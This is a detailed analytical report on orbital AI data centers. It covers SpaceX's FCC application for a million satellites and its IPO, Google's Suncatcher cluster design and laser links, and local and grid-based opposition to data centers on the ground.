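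Directors normally have a duty not to take for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company. In its charter, SpaceX gave up most of its claim to such opportunities. A director may pursue one elsewhere, even one SpaceX might have wanted, unless it came to them expressly and solely through a role at SpaceX. Harrison could therefore help Google develop Suncatcher's orbital data centers without first offering the idea to SpaceX. The waiver concerns business opportunities, however, and would not obviously allow him to share SpaceX's confidential information.

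At least one other shareholder had large dealings of this kind. Antonio Gracias, another SpaceX director, runs the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. xAI leases computing equipment from Valor under three agreements worth $20.2 billion in total, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. SpaceX's other shareholders have more reason to worry about the price of these leases than about the price of Google's contract, because SpaceX's group is paying a director's firm, whereas Google pays SpaceX.

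### Harrison's resignation

Harrison left SpaceX's board on November 4, 2026. SpaceX said he had no disagreement with the company over its operations, policies or practices. According to IT之家, Musk wrote on X that Harrison left because his job at Alphabet created too many conflicts of interest with his work as a director. Musk also praised him as an outstanding board member.

The conflict Musk described had existed since February, when SpaceX acquired xAI and began competing with Google in AI, so the timing of Harrison's resignation may have had another cause. SpaceX and Musk's car company, Tesla, had reportedly formed independent committees to consider a merger, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years*. Because Musk leads both companies, a merger would draw close attention to the independence of every director.

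Google announced its order from Blue Origin fifteen days after Harrison left. No evidence connects the two events, and a launch contract of that size normally takes longer than two weeks to negotiate. But if Google buys launches from SpaceX in the future, it will no longer have an executive on SpaceX's board.

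## SpaceX's own orbital plan and its offer to investors

If Google builds data centers in orbit, it will compete with SpaceX for customers. Between January and June 2026, SpaceX applied to launch a million data-center satellites, took over Musk's AI company and sold shares to the public with orbital computing at the center of its pitch.

### One million satellites

SpaceX filed its application on January 30 with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses satellites to use radio frequencies. It presented its satellites as a step toward "Kardashev II", a civilization that uses the whole output of its star. The term comes from the Kardashev scale, which a public notice from the FCC (2026) explains is a hypothetical ranking of civilizations by their technology. The satellites' immediate purpose was to supply computing power for AI without drawing on electricity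 grids.

SpaceX calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing annually, according to the data-center contractor Introl (2026). The world's data centers drew an average of about 55 gigawatts in 2025. Rockets would have to carry more than 300 times as much payload as they did worldwide in 2025 to lift a million tonnes in a year.

A letter that SpaceX (2026) sent the FCC on May 29 roughly describes a single satellite, which would weigh 3 tonnes and have an area of 800 square meters, including 100 for the body and radiators. By Turyshev's calculation, the remaining 700 square meters of solar panels would power about one rack of GPUs. But at the application's ratio of 100 kilowatts per tonne, the same satellite would produce 300 kilowatts, enough for two and a half racks. To do that, its panels would have to lose no output as they age and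 turn more than 30 percent of the sunlight into electricity, which takes the best and most expensive cells. Either the ratio is optimistic or SpaceX expects to build satellites that are much lighter for their power than this one.

The letter also lists the orbits.

| Altitude | Type of orbit | Maximum number of satellites |
|---|---|---|
| 550–568 km | Tilted about 30 degrees to the equator | 99,900 |
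| 565–585 km | Sun-synchronous | 99,980 |
| 686–718 km | Tilted about 30 degrees | 249,750 |
| 707–744 km | Sun-synchronous | 244,860 |
| 946–978 km | Tilted about 30 degrees | 249,750 |
| 967–1,002 km | Sun-synchronous | 253,880 |

The maximums add up to about 1.2 million, so SpaceX has some choice over how to distribute its million satellites. Half of those positions are in orbits tilted about 30 degrees, which pass through the Earth's shadow on every revolution. Satellites there would lose much of the extra sunlight that makes orbit attractive.

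The data center satellites would exchange data by laser with one another and with SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which already have radio links to the ground. The data center satellites would use their own radios only when a laser failed. Starlink gives SpaceX an advantage over Google, which has no satellite internet network and would have to build or rent its connection to users.

### Musk's forecast and the merger with xAI

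At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Musk said that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two years, or three at the latest, which would be January 2029 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Google is taking the data center race off-planet*). For this forecast to come true, SpaceX would have to launch, power and cool its chips in orbit for less than a company on the ground pays to run the same chips.

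On February 2, three days after filing the application, SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX described orbital data centers as the long-term answer to AI's need for electricity, according to Space Coast Daily's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* (2026). The merger gave SpaceX its own AI developer that could use them.

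xAI also needed a great deal of money. ABI Research's *SpaceX’s IPO* puts the AI division's losses at about $6.4 billion in 2025. SpaceX could support it with income from Starlink and raise more by selling shares, which would have been reason enough for a merger even if every data center stayed on the ground.

Because Musk controlled both companies, SpaceX restated its past accounts as if it had already owned xAI, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The prospectus therefore showed large AI losses from before SpaceX had bought an AI company.

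### What the prospectus told investors

SpaceX told investors that it expected to start deploying AI satellites in 2028, according to the venture investor Tunguz. The military news site SpaceWar reports an eventual target of 100 gigawatts a year. Even if the first satellites launch on time, SpaceX will have at most about a year to make orbit the cheapest place for AI before Musk's deadline.

Futurum's *SpaceX S-1* reports that SpaceX spent $12.7 billion on AI in 2025 and $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about three-quarters of its total spending that quarter. Nearly all of this must have gone to chips and data centers on the ground, since SpaceX's planned start on orbital data centers was still two years away.

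SpaceX was much more cautious in its list of risks than Musk had been. It wrote that its plans for orbital AI and industry in space "involve significant technical complexity and unproven technologies, and may not achieve commercial viability", as quoted in The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). It also warned of the "harsh and unpredictable environment of space", according to Reuters. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* contrasts these warnings with Musk's remark in Davos that orbital AI was a "no-brainer".

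The contrast is fair, but American law requires companies to list their risks, and doing so protects them from lawsuits. Even a company that fully expected to succeed would have included a general warning like this one.

SpaceX warned that large-scale orbital AI would take "significantly more" chips "than are currently available to us", in a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware. Its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis uses 300 megawatts for about 220,000 GPUs. At that rate, adding 100 gigawatts a year would require more than 70 million GPUs annually.

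SpaceX hopes to ease the shortage with Terafab, a chip-making project with Tesla and Intel. But it told investors that the project might fail and that neither partner had to stay in it long term. SpaceWar estimates that Terafab's planned chip would have to close a five- or six-generation gap in manufacturing technology. The orbital plan also depends on frequent, cheap Starship flights.

### The June listing

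According to the financial data company PitchBook (2026), the $135 offering price values SpaceX at $1.78 trillion, nearly 48 times the revenue PitchBook forecast for 2026.

SpaceX had planned to raise $75 billion, according to Particle News. The banks running the sale then used their full option to buy additional shares, SpaceX (2026) announced, so the final total was probably higher. No company had raised so much in an initial public offering. Anthropic took the record in November with a base offering of about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported.

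SpaceX's shares closed their second day of trading at $192.50. By late July they had fallen below the offering price. In late October they were about 8 percent above the offering price and a quarter below the second-day close.

It is hard to say how much of the price reflects hopes for orbital computing. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor known for his company valuations, valued SpaceX at more than $500 billion below the offering price. SpaceWar attributes the gap to investors' hopes for computing in orbit, but they may simply have been more optimistic than Damodaran about Starlink, rockets or xAI.

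### Renting out computers on the ground

PitchBook expected SpaceX to earn $16.3 billion from AI infrastructure in 2026, more than from Starlink or from launches. The growth came from renting ground-based computers to Anthropic and Google.

Under the Anthropic contract, announced in early May, SpaceX was to supply all of Colossus 1's computing power by the end of that month: 300 megawatts and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to To Vima. Anthropic's monthly payments run through May 2029 and total nearly $45 billion. ABI Research reports that the contract also covers Colossus II, a second group of computers, which probably explains why later GPU counts are about 325,000.

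Babu reported that Anthropic had expressed interest in orbital computing, but neither company appears to have announced a price, a date or a commitment for it. The contract is strong evidence that AI companies will pay for more computing power, but weak evidence that they want it in orbit. Anthropic gave up nothing by expressing interest, and it had good reason to be agreeable to a company that was about to supply it with so many chips.

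Anthropic's rent of about $3,800 per GPU per month works out to roughly $34,000 a year for each kilowatt of computing, based on Colossus 1's power per chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for that kilowatt costs about $700 a year, or 2 percent of the rent, so free sunlight would save a customer very little. Orbit would be more attractive if it let SpaceX run chips that it could not connect to a grid, but in May SpaceX had enough capacity on the ground to rent a whole data center to a competitor.

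### The objections and SpaceX's answers

Astronomers, environmental groups and competing satellite companies filed objections to the million satellites with the FCC, mostly by March 6. SpaceX answered ten days later in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026).

The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to reject the application, and other astronomers' organizations also objected, fearing that sunlight reflected by the satellites would spoil observations and brighten the night sky. SpaceX replied that it would shade and tilt the satellites' surfaces, aiming, but not promising, to keep them fainter than magnitude 7, just beyond what most people can see in a very dark sky. The satellites would be large, at 70 to 75 meters according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

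The satellites' heat is a harder problem for astronomers than their reflected sunlight. SpaceX can turn a solar panel to reduce its reflection, but a data center has to give off its heat in some direction, and its radiators would glow in infrared light. SpaceX acknowledged that infrared telescopes could detect this heat and offered to help the National Science Foundation develop guidelines, since no widely accepted standard exists.

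Amazon argued that the satellites would form a "wall" in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX answered that they would occupy only 0.005 percent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometers. It calculated this by drawing a tube one kilometer wide along each orbit and dividing the tubes' total volume by that of the region. But SpaceX intends to pack the satellites into a few narrow bands. In the band from 686 to 718 kilometers, the same method gives about 0.13 percent, roughly 25 times as much. Even the higher figure is a poor guide to collision risk, because satellites cross one another's paths at several kilometers per second and the risk depends on how reliably they can steer.

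SpaceX has a good record of steering its satellites. It wrote that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive. In its May letter, it estimated that a satellite that failed below 600 kilometers would fall out of orbit within two years and have a 0.03 to 0.07 percent chance of hitting a large object first. If 1 percent of the roughly 200,000 satellites planned at those heights failed, about 2,000 would be dead and they would cause, on average, almost one collision.

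SpaceX left the solar panels out of this estimate, arguing from its own tests that a hit on their thin film would produce little debris. The panels make up seven-eighths of the satellite's area. If the risk grows in proportion to area, including the panels would raise it to between 0.2 and 0.6 percent, above the FCC's usual limit of 0.1 percent. The estimate also covers only the lowest fifth of the constellation. SpaceX asked the FCC to approve the higher satellites too, and promised to file their debris analysis before launching them. A dead satellite stays up much longer at those heights because the air is thinner.

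The objectors also worried that satellites leave metal particles in the upper atmosphere when they burn up, and scientists do not yet understand their effects well. SpaceX plans to dispose of all its satellites below 600 kilometers this way. If each lasted five years, about 110 would burn up every day. SpaceX called questions about this reasonable and offered to start with far fewer satellites, measure the effects and time some re-entries so that scientists could observe them. But it rejected a formal environmental review, arguing that the American law requiring such reviews does not apply in space and that other agencies already review launches.

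The Center for Space Environmentalism (2026) replied that SpaceX had dismissed environmental concerns as "baseless fearmongering", but SpaceX had used that phrase about its competitors' collision estimates. The group's criticism of the proposed remedy was stronger, because SpaceX offered to study the pollution but did not name a level at which it would stop launching. The group was still objecting in September, in its *Response to the SpaceX Ex Parte communication re* (2026).

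Some of the objectors had commercial reasons to oppose the plan. Blue Origin, which applied in March for its own orbital data centers, asked the FCC to state that SpaceX's license would not give SpaceX a right to particular orbits. SpaceX replied that it had never claimed such a right. It also accused Amazon of contradicting itself by calling the plan both unlikely to happen and harmful to competition. But both can be true, because a license for satellites that never fly may still discourage others from planning to use the same orbits.

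### The FCC's approval

On March 11, five days after Amazon's petition, FCC chairman Brendan Carr wrote on X that Amazon should worry about its own late satellites instead of filing petitions against companies that were launching thousands.

The FCC approved the application on November 25. It ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its authority (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The approval therefore does not settle whether SpaceX's answers on those subjects were adequate. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", and pointed out that no other licensing agency could take its concerns into account.

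The FCC normally requires a company to launch half of its satellites within six years and all of them within nine. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX asked the FCC to waive these deadlines and a bond worth up to $5 million, arguing that its backup radios would not keep anyone else from using the same frequencies. The FCC set more lenient deadlines instead. SpaceX has to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10 percent of the constellation by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

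The first deadline falls almost five years after Musk's forecast ends, so SpaceX could miss his date by years and still keep its license. The later deadlines are much harder to meet. If SpaceX had launched half of the satellites by November 2038, it would have to launch almost 700 a day for the next two years to finish. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million. SpaceX will have to report twice a year how many satellites it has launched and how many it has taken out of service.

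### What SpaceX has flown

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that SpaceX has launched a satellite built for AI computing. MarketScale's *SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Just Crossed From Speculation to Strategy* (2026) claimed in June that SpaceX had "working hardware in orbit" but did not identify the hardware. The claim may refer to Starlink satellites or to computers that SpaceX launched for other companies.

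SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit and years of experience building them cheaply, linking them by laser and steering them around one another. Google has nothing comparable. But Starlink satellites relay internet traffic, which has not required SpaceX to cool a rack of AI chips in a vacuum or keep it working under radiation. Google began testing four of its own AI chips in orbit in October.

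## Local opposition and grid limits on the ground

Google launched its first AI chips into orbit while it was still fighting for permission to build data centers in American towns. After the October launch, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that AI infrastructure in space "seems increasingly attractive" as companies face a backlash at home. That backlash could explain Suncatcher only if orbit offered Google a way out of its disputes on the ground soon enough to help.

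### Indianapolis and Hermantown

In 2025 Google asked Indianapolis to rezone 468 acres of farmland in Franklin Township for a data center that WIBC valued at $1 billion. Residents campaigned against it for months. According to WFYI, they argued that it would use large amounts of water and electricity and bring little tax revenue and only a handful of permanent jobs. WRTV's *Google withdraws rezoning petition for proposed data center in Franklin Township* reports that hundreds of opponents came to the council meeting on September 22, some chanting "We won't pay Google's bills". Google's lawyer then withdrew the request.

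Google gave no immediate reason for withdrawing its data center proposal, according to Axios' *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025). But Mirror Indy's *Google withdraws southside data center proposal* (2025) reports that a majority of the council opposed the project, so Google would probably have lost the vote. One organizer warned that Google could file a new request after three months.

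Google wanted to build 1.7 million square feet of data center on more than 200 acres in a rural residential area of Hermantown, a small city outside Duluth, Minnesota. On October 26, 2026, protesters chanted for two hours and the city council canceled its meeting. Four days later, the council admitted 85 people, heard four hours of mostly hostile comments and unanimously approved the project just before midnight, according to MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026).

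By then Google had dropped a request for up to $80 million in property tax breaks, cut the plan from four buildings to three, limited their height to 33 feet and agreed to monitor nearby private wells. A $210 million agreement protects the city if Google abandons the site. One resident told the council that Google had "changed as little as possible". The project could still be blocked. Three lawsuits challenge the environmental review, the zoning change and the ownership of the land, and Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota* mentions a separate inquiry into the electricity supply.

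These concessions were cheap for Google. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending came to about $80 million every three and a half hours. If Google can win local consent at this price, it has little reason to put data centers in orbit, though it isn't clear that money would have changed the outcome in Indianapolis.

### How many projects opponents stop

The most widely quoted national figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the group's second-quarter count was 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects it began tracking in that period.

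These totals combine blocked and delayed projects, which are very different losses. An earlier Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, lists them separately. Over two years, opponents blocked $18 billion worth of projects and delayed another $46 billion. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of the $130 billion and delayed the rest.

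Relae, which counts only cancellations, found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth a combined $64 billion, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the projects and stopped four with zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five. Under Relae's method, Indianapolis would count as a withdrawal and Hermantown would not appear.

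Sightline Climate, an energy research firm, tracks whether data centers open on time. More than a quarter of the 110 due in 2025 were late, but the firm knew of only nine cancellations as of February 2026, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the 140 projects due in 2026 to open late or never. The firm blamed power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition, and a project can easily face all three.

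Construction has nevertheless reached a record. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026) reports figures from the property company CBRE for the first half of 2026. Capacity in the main North American markets was 10.9 gigawatts, 34 percent more than a year before, and another 7.5 gigawatts was under construction. So far, opposition has slowed the growth of data centers on the ground without stopping it. But much of this construction received its permits before the protests of 2026, so their effect may not show for another year or two.

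### Pauses and bans

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state environmental permits for those that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause lasts until the state finishes studying how they affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

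Legislators in 14 other states had considered data center bans or delays by July, but six of the bills had failed and a governor had vetoed another, according to S&P Global (2026). The vetoed bill, in Maine, would have paused data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

Cities and counties have acted much more often, though estimates of how often vary enormously:

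- The Bipartisan Policy Center identified 54 local moratoriums in July, according to Duane Morris' *Local governments push back against data center development* (2026).
- The National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had at least attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) also cites a Georgia Tech count of almost 40 moratoriums in Georgia alone, which suggests that both national figures are too low.
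- Another tracker was approaching 600 local measures on December 2, up from 28 a year earlier, according to Lansing (2026), in *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?*. But it includes ordinary regulations, which may allow a data center to go ahead under stricter conditions.

By November 4, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centers and chosen the more restrictive side in 46, according to Greenwood (2026), *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Most of the resulting pauses are short, however, and the National League of Cities found only three permanent bans. In Memphis, where SpaceX has its Colossus 1 data center, the council split 6–6 on an 18-month pause and then passed one of 135 days. Boise's moratorium has not yet stopped any projects, because the city had no applications for very large data centers when it adopted the measure.

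### Waiting for the grid

A developer with every local permit still needs electricity. It applies to the utility for a connection, stating how much power it will need and when. Engineers then simulate the grid at its busiest hour, with a major line or power plant out of service, to find which parts would overload. The results depend on the other projects in the queue, so if one drops out, the engineers may have to repeat their work for the projects behind it.

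In May 2026, New York's queue for grid connections included requests from data centers for nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of which were added in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026). The state has never used more than about 34 gigawatts at once. But a queue exaggerates future demand because developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once.

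After the study, the utility has to order equipment and build. A large transformer often takes two years or more to arrive, and a new high-voltage line can take most of a decade because it needs permits along its whole route. The data center may take only two years to build, so it can be finished before it has enough power to run.

A data center's developer normally pays for its substation and the line that connects it to the grid. All electricity customers tend to share the cost of strengthening the wider grid, and new demand can also raise what they pay for power plants. PJM, which operates the grid from New Jersey to northern Illinois, holds auctions in which plants offer to be available when demand peaks. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. In December 2025, the auction for the year beginning in June 2027 reached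 a temporary cap of $333.44. Early in 2025, PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 gigawatts by 2030, with about 30 of them coming from data centers.

The latest of these prices is about $122 a year for each kilowatt. That is tiny compared with the roughly $34,000 a year that Anthropic pays SpaceX for a kilowatt of computing, but it matters to a household. If a utility passed on the full charge, the share for a family that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak would rise from about $32 a year to $365. Indianapolis lies outside PJM's territory, but the protesters there feared the same kind of increase.

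Delay costs an AI company far more than expensive electricity does, because a kilowatt of computing that sits idle for a year earns no rent. Google could therefore afford to pay a lot for power that arrived before a grid connection would.

### What Google has said about its motives

When Google announced Suncatcher in November 2025, it noted that the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times as much power as humanity's total electricity production, and that computing in orbit could grow very large while using few of the Earth's resources. This argument covers land and water as well as power, but it concerns a limit that AI might reach after decades of growth.

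Reporters have described a more immediate purpose. Reuters' *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026) mentions easing "pressure on electricity grids, land and cooling systems", which is still close to Google's explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds the backlash from residents and politicians, but Google does not appear to have given local opposition as a reason for the project.

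The dates don't fit that explanation well either. Google announced Suncatcher about six weeks after it withdrew from Indianapolis, but its researchers had already designed a satellite cluster and tested chips under radiation, which must have taken much longer. Most of the local restrictions came afterward. Opposition may have strengthened Google's interest in 2026, but it probably didn't start the project.

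### Testing the argument for orbit

The backlash could still be a good reason to continue with Suncatcher, whatever Google's original motives were. The argument needs four premises:

1. Demand for AI computing will keep growing for many years.
2. Grids and local governments will prevent companies from meeting that demand on the ground.
3. Satellites avoid these limits.
4. Satellites will become affordable while the limits still matter.

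There is good evidence that demand is still growing. CBRE found that only 1.4 percent of data center capacity in the main markets was vacant, and that customers had already leased 80 percent of what was under construction.

The premise about limits on the ground is much less certain. A company that loses in one township can try another township, state or country, which is easier than building in orbit. TechSpot reports that opposition is also spreading abroad, with campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. But Lansing says data center moratoriums were not an issue three years ago, which makes it hard to predict how strong the opposition will be in 2035. Congress may debate a national moratorium in 2027, while President Trump has urged mayors and governors to welcome data centers.

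Satellites would avoid the obstacles Google met in Indianapolis and Hermantown, since they need no farmland, local water supply or grid connection. They also need fewer permissions. SpaceX got its license for a million satellites from a single federal agency in ten months, despite objections from astronomers and competitors, whereas a company building on the ground has to persuade one council after another. But satellites need the same scarce chips and memory as data centers on the ground, as well as rockets to launch them.

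The argument is weakest on timing, because Google doesn't expect launches to become cheap enough until the mid-2030s, and most of the restrictions now in force will expire long before then.

| Date | On the ground | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Memphis's 135-day pause ends | |
| June 30, 2027 | The pause in Edmond, Oklahoma, ends | |
| About July 2027 | New York expects to finish its study | |
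| Early 2029 | Google expects power from a restarted nuclear plant in Iowa | Google plans its first heavy-lift Suncatcher launch |
| Mid-2030s | Google expects up to 500 megawatts from new small reactors | Launches may become cheap enough for orbital data centers |

Governments could extend these pauses, as Edmond has already done once. But if satellites don't become affordable until 2035, they won't help a company that needs computing power in 2027.

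### Nearer remedies

The quickest way to avoid waiting for a grid connection is to generate power at the data center. Robert Montejo, a partner at the law firm Duane Morris who represents developers, says that many new projects include their own generation and batteries. Developers can then open a data center before its grid connection is ready, or request a smaller connection. But TechSpot notes that on-site power, especially from natural gas, can increase opposition because neighbors then have a power plant nearby as well as a data center.

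Google has also signed contracts for nuclear and geothermal power. In October 2025 it agreed to buy most of the output of Duane Arnold, a nuclear plant in Iowa that can produce about 600 megawatts. The plant closed in 2020, and its owner, NextEra Energy, plans to restart it in early 2029. Google plans to launch its first rack-sized satellites in the same quarter. Ten of them, at 120 kilowatts each, would provide 1.2 megawatts of computing, about one five-hundredth of the plant's capacity.

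In 2024, Google signed an agreement with Kairos Power, which is developing small reactors, for up to 500 megawatts by 2035, starting around 2030. Google is also supporting a 115-megawatt geothermal project in Nevada by Fervo Energy, which drills into hot rock and circulates water through it. New reactors are often late, and both companies still have to show that they can build at this scale. But even if a reactor came online five years late, it would arrive at about the same time as an affordable orbital data center.

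Reducing demand at peak hours may help sooner than any new power plant. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year, and utilities build new plants and lines largely for the few dozen hours when demand is highest. A data center that can cut its use in those hours puts much less strain on the system. This is easier with training, which can usually wait a few hours, than with chatbots, whose users need prompt replies. Google signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority in August 2025, promising to postpone some of its AI work when the grid is short of power.

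A satellite would face interruptions too, since the eclipses at Google's chosen altitude add up to as much as 300 hours of darkness a year. If Google is willing to pause computing during eclipses, it could accept shorter pauses on the ground and perhaps get its grid connection earlier.

None of these remedies would satisfy a resident who objects to the building itself. Hermantown residents had serious complaints about noise, lost farmland and a council that they felt had sided with a corporation, and more power would not address any of these. Moving the data center to orbit would remove the building altogether, which is the main advantage of orbit over a nuclear contract.

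### Starting early

Defenders of Suncatcher can reply that slow programs have to start long before anyone needs them. Google launched four chips in 2026 and plans to launch several rack-sized satellites in 2029. If each later step also takes about three years, Google would complete two more by 2035. A competitor that waited until launches were cheap to build its first prototype would then be almost a decade behind.

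This is a good argument for a small research program. A few satellites cost Google very little compared with its spending on the ground, and they could become valuable if launch prices fall and communities keep refusing data centers. But the argument would hold even without local opposition, because growing demand for electricity could still make orbit useful eventually. Opposition makes the investment somewhat more likely to pay off.

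Google's spending does not suggest that it is moving away from data centers on the ground. It has ordered one heavy-lift launch for Suncatcher, while Alphabet's capital spending reached $51 billion in a single quarter. The claim that local opposition is pushing Google into orbit would be much easier to believe if the company began reserving dozens of launches while giving up sites like Hermantown.

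## Google's design for 81 satellites flying in formation

Each satellite Google plans to launch in 2029 may have about as much computing capacity as one server rack, while a large data center on the ground has thousands of racks. To compete with such a data center, the satellites would have to share work as closely as neighboring racks do.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed a way to do this in the paper that accompanied Google's announcement in November 2025. Their example is a cluster of 81 satellites, two kilometers across, with lasers carrying data between them. At 120 kilowatts per satellite, the cluster would have almost 10 megawatts of computing power, so it would take about a hundred clusters to match a one-gigawatt data center.

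### One large structure or many small ones

The alternative is a single huge spacecraft in which ordinary cables connect the chips, as the startup Starcloud has proposed. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues decided against this because the structure would be far too large for any rocket, so people or robots would have to assemble it in space. It would also need extra material to hold it together and would be cumbersome to steer away from debris. *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (Pénot and Balakrishnan, 2026) adds that a large structure is hard to keep pointed in the right direction and that its parts would heat unevenly.

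Google could start with two separate satellites and add more over time. Wang and colleagues point out that if debris destroyed one, the others could take over its work and Google would have to replace only that satellite.

A large satellite doesn't necessarily need assembly in orbit, though. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, 2026) describes a 16-megawatt satellite that would fit into a single Starship and unroll into a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long. Each of its 16,000 panels would have solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and chips in between. Copper wires would carry 800 gigabits per second between neighboring panels, so the design avoids Google's hardest communications problem.

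This satellite would have more computing power than Google's whole cluster, but its designers assume custom versions of nearly every component. It would also be hard to move out of the way of debris, a problem that *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) raises for any data center a kilometer or more in size. Google could use much more conventional satellites if it can connect them.

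### Why ordinary satellite links are too slow

When many chips train a model together, each usually works on different data, and they have to combine their corrections to the model before the next step. If the model consists of 100 billion numbers and the correction to each takes two bytes, a full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Sending it would take 16 seconds at 100 gigabits per second, but 0.16 seconds at 10 terabits per second. If the calculations for each step took one second, chips on the slower link would spend most of their time waiting.

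On the ground, Google gives each TPU a connection of hundreds of gigabits per second. Commercial lasers for satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, which all the chips on a satellite would have to share. Starlink's lasers are at the top of this range and work over distances of up to 5,400 kilometers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want about 10 terabits per second on each link, a hundred times the top of that range.

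Inference requires moving less data, but distance can slow it down too. A model too big for one satellite has to be split across several, which must pass data from one to the next for each new word or word fragment. Wang and colleagues calculate that satellites spread evenly around an orbit could be 4,900 kilometers apart, which would add at least 16.4 milliseconds to each word or fragment and limit a user to about 60 per second. Across Google's two-kilometer cluster, the delay would be at most 6.7 microseconds.

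Gaalema and colleagues think orbit is better suited to inference than to training in the near term, because some users can wait for an answer, whereas training requires tight synchronization. Starting with inference is reasonable. Google's faster links would matter most if the company later wanted to train large models in orbit, or to run models that don't fit on one satellite.

### The link budget

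Engineers check whether a link can work by calculating its link budget, which shows how much of the transmitter's power reaches the receiver. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the example of a 5-watt infrared laser link with a 10-centimeter telescope at each end.

A laser beam spreads as it travels. After 5,000 kilometers, its radius is at least 95 meters, and the receiving telescope catches only about one three-millionth of the light, or 1.6 microwatts at best. The fast transceivers used in ground data centers need about 10 microwatts for each wavelength. Google would use 24 wavelengths at once, which would require 240 microwatts, or 150 times what arrives.

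Moving the satellites closer solves this. The area of the spot grows with the square of the distance, so the received power falls in proportion:

received power ∝ 1 / distance²

To receive 150 times as much power, the satellites have to be about 12 times closer (the square root of 150), or roughly 400 kilometers apart. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the practical limit at about 300 kilometers.

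Each of the 24 wavelengths carries its own stream of 400 gigabits per second, for a total of 9.6 terabits per second. The receiver separates the wavelengths much as a prism separates colors. This technique, dense wavelength-division multiplexing, is standard in optical fibers on the ground. Packing the wavelengths more tightly could raise the total to 12.8 terabits per second.

The satellites could be hundreds of kilometers apart and still have links of nearly 10 terabits per second. Google wants them much closer together so that it can use more beams. At short range, a beam hardly spreads, so almost all of its light enters the receiving telescope. For a beam with radius *a* and wavelength λ, this holds up to a distance of about π*a*²/λ. A beam 10 centimeters wide can travel about 5 kilometers before it spreads much. A beam half as wide can travel only a quarter as far, but four of them fit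 into the same telescope opening.

| Maximum distance | Beams in a 10-centimeter opening | Total capacity at 9.6 terabits per beam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1 | 9.6 terabits per second |
| 1.25 km | 4 | 38 terabits per second |
| 0.32 km | 16 | 154 terabits per second |

Google's satellites would fly 100 to 200 meters from their nearest neighbors, close enough for each link to use 16 beams. Together, the beams would need almost 4 milliwatts at the receiver. That explains why Beals wrote in Google's announcement that the links need thousands of times the usual power, although a single beam needs only about 150 times as much.

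The lasers also have to stay on target. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues would allow the beam to wander by only 5 millimeters over 5 kilometers, an angle of one microradian. Commercial satellite lasers already point this accurately over thousands of kilometers, but lasers in the cluster would also have to follow constantly moving neighbors without losing the connection. Seen from a satellite that keeps facing the Sun, a neighbor's direction swings by about 20 degrees to either side twice per orbit.

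### The bench test

Google built a demonstration link from off-the-shelf components. One pair of transceivers sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap, which showed that data-center equipment can work without a fiber between the two ends.

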